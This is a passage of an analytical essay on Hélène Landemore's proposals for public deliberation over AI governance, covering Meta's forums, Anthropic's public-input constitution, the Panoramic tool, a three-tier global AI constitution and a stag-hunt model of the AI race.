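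Participants in Meta's 2023 forum overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots should draw on a user's past conversations as long as the user knows. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits the forum with influencing its policy on chatbot memory, its notices to users and a more neutral default style. The 2024 participants also supported chatbot memory and preferred agents adapted to their own culture. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that they also liked human-like agents that respond to emotional cues.

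These answers suited Meta, which had asked how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", not whether they should. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* presents the results as broad support for personalised AI. The company may be right about what people want, but when the public recommends something a company already had good commercial reasons to do, an outsider cannot tell whether the public influenced the company.

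Landemore's sharpest complaint in 2024 was about secrecy. She said even she didn't know what had happened to the recommendations, and that the forums sounded "more and more like a big PR push". Meta and Stanford have since promised fuller disclosure, calls with former participants and support for independent researchers to study the data. Meta's accounts of what the forums influenced, updated in March 2026, partly address her complaint, but they still don't cover the recommendations one by one or identify which ones Meta rejected. OpenAI was more open about this because it discussed proposals it had turned down.

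Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's AI forums at level 1 and the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts at level 4, because those rulings bind Meta. The board consists of lawyers and other experts, and Meta did not design it to represent the public. Meta has therefore chosen to be bound by a panel of outside experts but not by a random sample of its users. Aviv Ovadya had seen Meta's process from the inside. In a WIRED article excerpted by The Living Library, he called it a valuable proof of concept but said participants would need more power for it to be truly democratic.

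### Anthropic's constitution and interviews

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and evaluate principles for a chatbot. Anthropic removed duplicates, lightly edited the rest and trained a research model on them. Landemore stresses that this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. This suggests to her that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate.

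Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues say the exercise was arguably level 1, but could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would edit the principles and on what grounds it could reject them. That modest commitment would have let outsiders check whether the company kept to it.

Landemore's other example is an AI interviewer that questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages within a week in 2025. It asked, among other things, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The interviews reached more than twelve times as many people as Meta's biggest forum, but they were consultation rather than deliberation, because participants answered a machine's questions and did not have to persuade or listen to one another. All of them already used Claude, so the interviews left out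 people who avoid AI.

Landemore's objection to Martin Hilbert's opinion-collecting scheme also applies here, though she now accepts this kind of consultation as a quick first stage before discussion between people. Neither exercise changed who writes Claude's rules. Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

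### Who should pay?

Landemore doesn't doubt that the people who run these programmes are sincere, but she says relying on the companies is "kind of a joke" because their incentives are "completely misaligned with the common good". She argues that a platform where people from different cultures can deliberate is a public good, and that it needs public funding because nobody is likely to make much money from it.

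Even Siu, associate director of the Stanford laboratory that runs Meta's forums, accepts part of this. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) says voluntary experiments are not enough and asks policymakers to create frameworks that encourage public deliberation. Landemore would also like the laboratory to have more competition. She told Democracy Technologies that it represents one team and one model, has its own incentives and does not share much of its data.

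Public funding would remove the profit motive, but it wouldn't necessarily give citizens more power. The French end-of-life convention could only advise the government, so it too was at level 1. But voters can punish a government for ignoring an assembly, whereas Meta's users have no vote on who runs Meta.

### Panoramic and the French research on bias

Landemore was proud that European teams were working with public bodies such as France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council. One product of this work is Panoramic, a Make.org tool that answers people's questions about the records of a citizens' assembly. A search engine finds passages that match the meaning of a question rather than its exact words, and a language model writes an answer from the 30 to 50 passages found. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, reduces the risk that the model will invent something, because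 it uses the assembly's records and not only its training.

David Mas of Make.org told Democracy Technologies that the tool does not make things up when people ask honest questions, though it sometimes misses things. He saw access as its main benefit, because nobody watches three-hour videos of plenary sessions. In an early test, half the people Make.org brought to the site used the tool.

Landemore values Panoramic as a tool for open government. It lets outsiders find out which experts an assembly heard and what they said, and it could help millions of voters if a referendum followed. She does not regard it as mass deliberation, and told Mas that it was "mostly regurgitating what the experts said". Panoramic drew on the final report and videos of the plenary sessions, but as far as she could tell nobody had recorded the small groups in which citizens talked to each other, so users could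 learn little about how ordinary people had reasoned about euthanasia.

Mas accepted the point, but said citizens in the working groups usually do not want to be quoted. He proposed recording the discussions and publishing anonymous summaries. Landemore asked why he couldn't publish the raw exchanges with the names removed. He replied that people address each other by name, and that a distinctive way of speaking can identify someone.

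Summaries again raise the problem of bias, which Make.org was studying with Sciences Po and the CNRS, France's national research centre. Social scientists would consider how a summary should treat minority opinions, while AI researchers would measure the models' biases and try to correct them. Landemore sat on the committee overseeing the work. Mas hoped that AI would be less swayed by eloquence than people are. If Make.org published only summaries, the public would have no transcript to check them against and would have to trust the researchers that they were accurate.

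## Who does Landemore think should govern AI?

Landemore wants ordinary people to decide what AI is for and what it should never do, with a global citizens' assembly making the final decisions. She has argued for this since 2023. At first she looked to the United Nations to start the process, but in August 2026 she turned to the heads of the AI companies because she thought they could move faster.

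### From the UN to OpenAI's board

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the psychologist Gary Marcus told the US Congress that AI needed a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, objected that neither man had mentioned the public. Andrew Sorota was a researcher at the philanthropic initiative Schmidt Futures, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's digital minister. The three proposed a global assembly to agree on the boundaries of AI and draw up a universal bill of rights. Local assemblies would then write policies to suit their own political and legal systems. The UN would commission the process, and AI leaders, specialists in participation and former assembly members would help design and run it.

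Their precedent was the 2021–22 Conference on the Future of Europe, which combined four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens with a multilingual website and public events attended by about 700,000 people.

That November OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days. OpenAI was legally a nonprofit, and its board was supposed to put humanity's interests first. *We need to democratize AI*, by Landemore and the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, argued that the board gave way so easily partly because it lacked legitimacy. Four people had decided to dismiss Altman and had explained why only in the vaguest terms. Landemore and Tasioulas wanted at least "deliberative accountability", meaning that decision-makers must give reasons for what they decide. They proposed a citizens' assembly with members from all over the world to replace or join the appointed directors.

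The board's main problem was probably that it could do little to keep OpenAI's employees from leaving, rather than that it lacked legitimacy. Most of them had threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and they could have made the same threat to a citizens' assembly. Defying an assembly might have embarrassed them more, but the assembly would have had no better means of keeping them.

Landemore repeated the proposal in early 2024 with Rich Wilson, who works on democratic renewal, in *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens’ Assembly*, published by Democracy Without Borders. They also backed a plan to launch a permanent global assembly at a UN summit that September. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had said he would rather let the companies set reasonable boundaries for AI. Landemore and Wilson replied that the companies had a conflict of interest between profit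 and human welfare.

In her December 2023 article for the IMF, Landemore wrote that societies should "govern—rather than simply regulate—AI". She gave the example of AI's effect on the distribution of wealth, a political question that a product-safety regulator would not settle. She hoped that AI would help more people to deliberate, and that the resulting stronger democracies would make and enforce better rules for AI. She acknowledged that AI might damage democracy before this could happen.

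### The three-tier plan

By the summer of 2026 Landemore feared that a global assembly would come too late. In July more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 17 of them Nobel laureates, had signed "We Must Act Now", a statement urging economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it benefits society. Landemore agreed about the urgency, but complained that society appeared in the statement only as a beneficiary. In the magazine Noema, she proposed a global constitution for AI, an idea she credits to Michiel Bakker, one of the researchers behind the Habermas Machine. The public would write it in three stages, which she calls tiers.

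The first tier is a consultation in which the companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do for them, if anything, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. AI models would combine the answers into an interim draft within months. Landemore would also publish the results by region to avoid a false consensus. She expects Western respondents to stress individual privacy and precaution, and respondents in Africa and India to care more about development and control over their own data.

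In the second tier, people would discuss the draft with one another online, in real time, with AI facilitators, and could correct it or replace parts of it. Nathan Gardels says in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* that Engaged California, a platform hosted by the state government, is in effect doing this on AI's impact on work and society. Gardels edits Noema, so this is a friendly endorsement, and such a process is much easier to run in one American state than across the world.

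The third tier would bring citizens' assemblies to every country and region, with referendums where possible. Their conclusions would go to a global citizens' assembly, which could ratify the earlier text, amend it or replace it.

Landemore addresses the people she thinks could start this. She asks Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to open the next revision of Claude's constitution to the people who live with its consequences. She tells Altman to finish the work that OpenAI's 2023 grants began. She wants Mark Zuckerberg to turn Meta's Community Forums into a standing institution on the scale of Meta AI, which has about a billion monthly users, roughly 150,000 times the number of people who took part in Meta's largest forum. She asks governments for money, official standing and a commitment to act on the results. In her plan, the UN would convene the final assembly and guarantee that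 the companies did not own the process.

### Can the first tier be trusted?

Landemore concedes that chatbot users may not represent humanity. Even a sample of hundreds of millions can be badly skewed if some groups are missing. The sample would leave out people without internet access and, unless Chinese companies joined in, most people in China, where ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI are not officially available.

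The models that combine the answers have their own slant. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or more individualist than those of any society on Earth. They also tended to reduce the world's moral diversity to a narrower range.

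Outsiders would find it hard to see how a model had turned millions of answers into a draft. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft, which would create a record of their disagreements. This would help expose the quirks of a single model but would do less about a bias the models share, and The Economist's findings suggest that many of them lean the same way. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* proposes standards that the first tier could adopt. Summaries should be faithful to what people said, preserve their disagreements and allow readers to trace each claim back to the evidence, and the people represented should be able to contest them. Regional results would preserve some disagreement, but Landemore gives participants no way to challenge the first draft until the second tier.

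The first tier is also in tension with her earlier work. It looks very much like Martin Hilbert's opinion-collecting scheme, which she had rejected because nobody in it had to exchange reasons. In the IMF article, she had distinguished deliberation among humans from conversations between humans and "LLM impersonators", the software that represents opinion groups on Taiwan's pol.is platform.

Landemore defends the first tier as temporary. She says a document produced this way would have "limited legitimacy", and she expects human deliberation to supply better reasons and correct the mistakes. This is consistent with her earlier view that aggregated opinion could be a starting point. If time runs out, only the interim draft would exist, which she presents as an advantage because "we would not be left with nothing". But she starts with aggregation because AI may advance quickly, and on the fastest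 timelines deliberation would never replace it. Even with more time, a draft written by the models would frame all later discussion.

Her reliance on the companies is a sharper reversal, since in 2024 she called it a joke to depend on them. She now argues that no government has comparable reach or is moving fast enough to do this alone. That may be true, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest she described with Wilson. A company that chooses the wording, runs the model and holds the answers has many chances to shape the result without falsifying anything. Landemore relies on later tiers and the UN to prevent this. It would be simpler for an independent body to write the questions, receive the raw answers and publish the analysis, with the companies only delivering the questions. Landemore used one of the companies' products for her own essay. Noema disclosed that she had used Claude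 to brainstorm how the parts of the process would fit together.

### How would the constitution gain force?

Landemore answers the objection that her sample would be unrepresentative by pointing to early democratic constitutions. Men wrote most of them and excluded women, but later generations kept those constitutions and corrected the exclusion.

The comparison shows that a flawed founding document can improve, but gives little indication of how soon. American women had to campaign for decades to win a constitutional right to vote, which came in 1920, 133 years after the US Constitution was drafted. The Constitution also had an amendment procedure and a government to enforce the amendments. Landemore's plan relies on its third tier to make corrections, but that tier depends on governments and the UN, which have not agreed to it.

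The constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke, so violators damage their reputations. She adds that countries or companies that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research, favourable deals on chips and computing power, and diplomatic credibility.

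The declaration is a good example of a text gaining influence without legal force, but it had advantages that the AI constitution would lack. Governments negotiated and adopted it through the UN General Assembly in 1948. They later turned much of it into treaties, and the two main ones took effect only in 1976. Landemore says the declaration gained weight "over decades". This is hard to reconcile with her case for urgency, because a draft written in months would still need years to change anyone's behaviour.

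The material penalties could work faster, but somebody has to impose them. Excluding the United States, one of the two countries whose restraint matters most, would be hard because American companies and export rules control much of the supply of advanced chips. Landemore claims more modestly that a shared text would give a coalition something to organise around, whereas no norm exists now. That seems right, provided a coalition exists.

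### The race as a stag hunt

The August consultation would not ask directly how fast AI should advance. Landemore and Tang took up that question a month later, after Amodei called for slower progress and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the companies still cannot simply slow down because the leading labs are racing one another and the United States is racing China. The race with China gives American labs and officials their main argument against binding rules, that "if we slow down, China wins".

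Landemore and Tang think the AI race is closer to a "stag hunt" than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people see it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts the others. Landemore and Tang argue that a lab or country would likewise prefer a shared slowdown to a lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader, but would slow down only if it trusted its rivals to do the same.

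The payoffs below are invented to show how much trust this takes. Each cell lists lab A's payoff first and lab B's second.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that B paces. A's expected payoff is 4*p* from pacing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from racing, so pacing is better only if *p* is more than two thirds. This condition is harder to meet with several rivals, because a single defector can ruin the payoff from pacing. If A had four rivals and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of pacing, the chance that all four paced would be 66 per cent, just short of the threshold.

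The result also depends on what a lead is worth. If the payoff from racing alone is 3.5 instead of 3, *p* has to exceed 80 per cent. If it is 5, racing is better for A whatever B does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Assurance that B will pace would then not stop A from racing, and only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, would help.

Landemore and Tang say that assurance needs verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. But the labs engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a rival has little reason to believe them, and a rival government even less. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments.

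Whether this could work depends on whether governments see the AI race as a stag hunt. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins". Someone who believes that puts a very high value on racing alone. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that Trump also threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. In the example, a penalty greater than 1 for pacing makes racing the better choice for a lab, however much it trusts its rivals. This supports the claim that the international race drives the domestic one, but it suggests that the international race may be a prisoner's dilemma, at least to the White House.

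Tang had come close to saying so in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), written eight days before the joint essay. She argued that voluntary pledges fail because whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead. Her model was the Montreal Protocol, which set a date for phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A shared rule of this kind goes further than assurance.

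The public may value a slowdown more than the president does. In the five national polls that Hendrix collected, between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. An assembly could turn this unease into a considered demand that is harder for politicians to ignore, though it would still have to persuade the Chinese government.

Pacing need not apply to every kind of AI. In an interview recorded in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang said that safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating, and that developers should shift computing power to them from systems nobody understands. Someone with technical knowledge would have to decide which systems belong in each group.

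### What should an assembly decide?

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions respected those limits. They are badly suited to finding out why an AI system has failed, because that work is urgent and specialised and may involve information that is dangerous to share. There is no time to convene an assembly in an emergency, but one could decide in advance what officials would be allowed to do.

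Landemore's August plan mostly passes this test, because a constitution is largely about purposes and limits. She has never proposed that citizens should do without experts. In 2023 she and her co-authors accepted that specialised agencies might be part of the solution. In October 2026 she discussed on *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast, why officials, experts and companies should not decide these matters alone.

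The September proposal is harder to defend on these grounds, because the right pace depends on both values and technical facts. An assembly could say how much risk is acceptable, and evaluators could judge whether a lab had exceeded it. But the members could not inspect a model themselves, and security or commercial secrecy might keep some evidence from them. Their credibility would therefore depend on the evaluators', which is the problem the assembly was supposed to solve. It would help if the assembly, instead of the labs, appointed the evaluators and set the thresholds.

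Speed is a problem even for the first tier. AI companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence at a White House meeting on September 29, only 17 days after Amodei's appeal. Austin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also building a body to coordinate testing and incident reports. They say they modelled it on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. Unlike that organisation, which a government agency oversees, the AI companies' body has no overseer. Landemore's interim draft would take months, by which time such arrangements might be hard to undo. A permanent assembly of the kind she backed in 2024 could respond sooner, at least on questions it had already studied.

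In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Henry Farrell argues that real democracy is a struggle over power and resources, which good institutions can moderate but not replace, and that non-binding experiments like OpenAI's have little to do with it. The same objection could be made to Landemore's constitution. In 2023 she named the distribution of AI's gains and losses as a question for citizens, but a constitution minimal enough for most of the world to endorse would probably leave that question out.

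She can reply that her third tier involves governments and referendums, which do have power. The UN's leadership at least shares her concern. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Secretary-General António Guterres warning in September of an "extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a few companies and individuals. But the UN is an organisation of governments, so an assembly it convened would need strong safeguards to be independent of them, as Landemore and Tang require. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign supported by the Global Citizens' Assembly, is trying to get citizen deliberation into international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Landemore says the methods for the third tier already exist and that it lacks only a mandate, which the governments in the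 race would have to help provide.
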